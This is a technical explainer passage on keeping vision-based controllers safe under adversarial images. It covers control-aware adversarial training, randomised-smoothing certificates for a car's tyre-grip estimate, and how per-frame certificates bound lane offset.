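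The 2024 method stores V in a neural network instead of a grid, which makes it practical to include the time of day and cloud cover. Such a network can misclassify unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports such errors in seven of eight scenes after 2.4 minutes of training, and in none after about ten. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026), a controller based on the same kind of network drifted into an obstacle. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains controllers with a penalty that rises as their certified reachable sets grow.

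### Training images chosen for their effect on control

Most adversarial training looks for images that cause large perception errors. At a 2022 robotics conference, Agarwal and Chinchali, in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, proposed looking for images that make the resulting movement expensive. A decoder turns latent variables z into an image, a network plans waypoints from the image, and a controller follows them. The control cost J adds up the effort and the deviation from the desired path. Every stage is differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient of J all the way back to z. It minimises

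−J(z′) + κ · ‖z′ − z‖²

where z describes the original image and z′ the altered one. The first term favours images that lead to costly movement. The second keeps the new image close to the original, and κ sets the balance. For a taxiing aircraft, the search learned to blur the centreline as fog would. Agarwal and Chinchali added the worst images to the training set and retrained the network.

They compared the result with ordinary augmentation, which randomly changes contrast, brightness and blur. These are the improvements on unfamiliar test images:

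| Task | Unfamiliar images | Fall in waypoint error | Fall in control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a path on a flat map | larger, more varied obstacles | 66.1% | 33.6% |
| Robot arm picking up a ball | larger obstacles | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| Taxiing aircraft | night | 89.2% | 36.2% |

For the aircraft, the waypoint error fell by nearly 90% but the control cost fell by just over a third, so judging by waypoint error alone would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. The control cost is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it is calculated for a path planned from one image and ignores the new images the aircraft would receive along the way. A lower average cost also does not show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

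The gain on night images also depended partly on the decoder, which had trained on night images although the planning network had not, so the search could produce night-like scenes. An engineer without examples of an unfamiliar condition could not count on the same gain. On ordinary test images, the retrained network did about as well as the original and slightly worse than the network trained with standard augmentation. Agarwal and Chinchali did not test it against pixel attacks.

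### A certified friction estimate for a steering controller

Neither kind of retraining limits what an attacker can do with a new image. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, prove such a limit and pass it to a controller designed to tolerate errors within it. Their simulated car is given its position and heading, and uses the camera only to estimate tyre grip, which determines how fast it can safely drive. An attacker who makes a snowy road look sunny can therefore make the car go too fast.

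The proof uses randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying the image once, the system adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies and takes the most common answer. An attacker cannot change this answer if the L2 size of the perturbation is at most

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b) ]

Here p_a is the probability of the most common answer under noise, p_b is the probability of the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, r is 0.32. Yang, Kim and colleagues count only dangerous mistakes, so their p_b is the probability of the most likely unsafe answer. They don't count mistaking sun for snow, for example, because it slows the car down without endangering it.

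For a numerical estimate of grip, the system takes the median over the noisy copies. Grip here means cornering stiffness, the sideways force per radian of tyre slip, which ranges from about 20,000 newtons per radian on snow to 120,000 on dry asphalt. A perturbation of L2 size ε cannot move the median outside the range between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the estimates for the clean image. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those percentiles are 50,000 and 70,000 newtons per radian, the median for the attacked image must lie between them.

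The paper's theorem computes the interval from the clean image, which a car under attack does not have. The same argument works in reverse, so the altered image's percentiles enclose the clean median. But the true stiffness may differ from the clean median by some error β, so the interval must extend by β at both ends. For an altered image with a median of 60,000 and β = 5,000, the interval should run from 45,000 to 75,000, but the paper's formula gives only 50,000 to 70,000.

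The interval goes to an L1 adaptive controller. (L1 here is a measure of the control system, not a limit on pixel changes.) This controller predicts the car's motion, compares the prediction with the measured motion, and adjusts the steering to cancel the difference. It also chooses the highest speed at which it can handle every stiffness in the interval. If the interval contains the true stiffness, the car's state stays within some constant c₁ of its ideal state, and its steering within some constant c₂ of the ideal steering. Yang, Kim and colleagues prove that these constants exist but do not compute them for their car. To conclude that the car stays in its lane, an engineer would have to show that c₁ is smaller than the room available.

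In tests on three sets of road images, an attack raised the unprotected system's instability score from 0 to 200. With median smoothing, the score stayed at 0 under attack, and the car's speed was within about 1% of the unprotected car's speed when not attacked. But both versions averaged only about 16 (presumably metres per second), compared with 28 to 29 for an unprotected system that sorts roads into classes such as "snow". Smoothing that classifier preserved its speed but left it partly unstable under attack, with scores of 6 to 19 at the best noise level for each set of images.

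### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The classifier's certified budgets were small, ranging from about 0.6 at σ = 0.25 to 2.3 at σ = 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 2.3 allows each value to change by about 1.5 brightness levels. A patch that covers 5% of such an image and changes each value by half the range from black to white has an L2 size of about 43, far above the certified budgets. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) warns that people may mistake certificates like these for complete guarantees of safety.

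Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. With 100 noisy copies per frame and 20 frames per second, the network must run 2,000 times a second. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, practical certificates use cautious upper and lower limits on them, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes. These certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence. Noise can also lower accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that smoothing can shrink the region of images that a network assigns to a class.

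### From one certified frame to a safe drive

Whether a per-frame certificate keeps a car in its lane depends on how quickly the controller corrects errors. The car from the first section removes a fifth of its offset at each step and leaves its lane at 0.6 metres. Suppose a certificate proves that no permitted image can push it more than b metres per step. Then

offset(t+1) ≤ 0.8 · offset(t) + b

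and a car that starts near the centre can never be more than b/0.2, or 5b, away from it. If b is 0.1 metres, the offset stays below 0.5 metres and the car is safe. If b is 0.15 metres, the certificate is just as valid, but an attacker who achieves the full push every time can force the car out of its lane in eight frames. A slower controller that removes only a tenth of the offset per step would be unsafe even with b = 0.1, because its limit is 1 metre.

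The inequality must also hold on every frame. If a certificate covers each frame independently with 99.9% probability, it has only a 30% chance of covering all 1,200 frames in a minute of driving. An uncovered frame may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer limits how far that frame can push the car.

The controller therefore needs a safe response when the certified error is too large. The car in Yang, Kim and colleagues' work slows down as the interval widens and can always satisfy the conditions by stopping. A taxiing aircraft could also stop, but one in flight could not.
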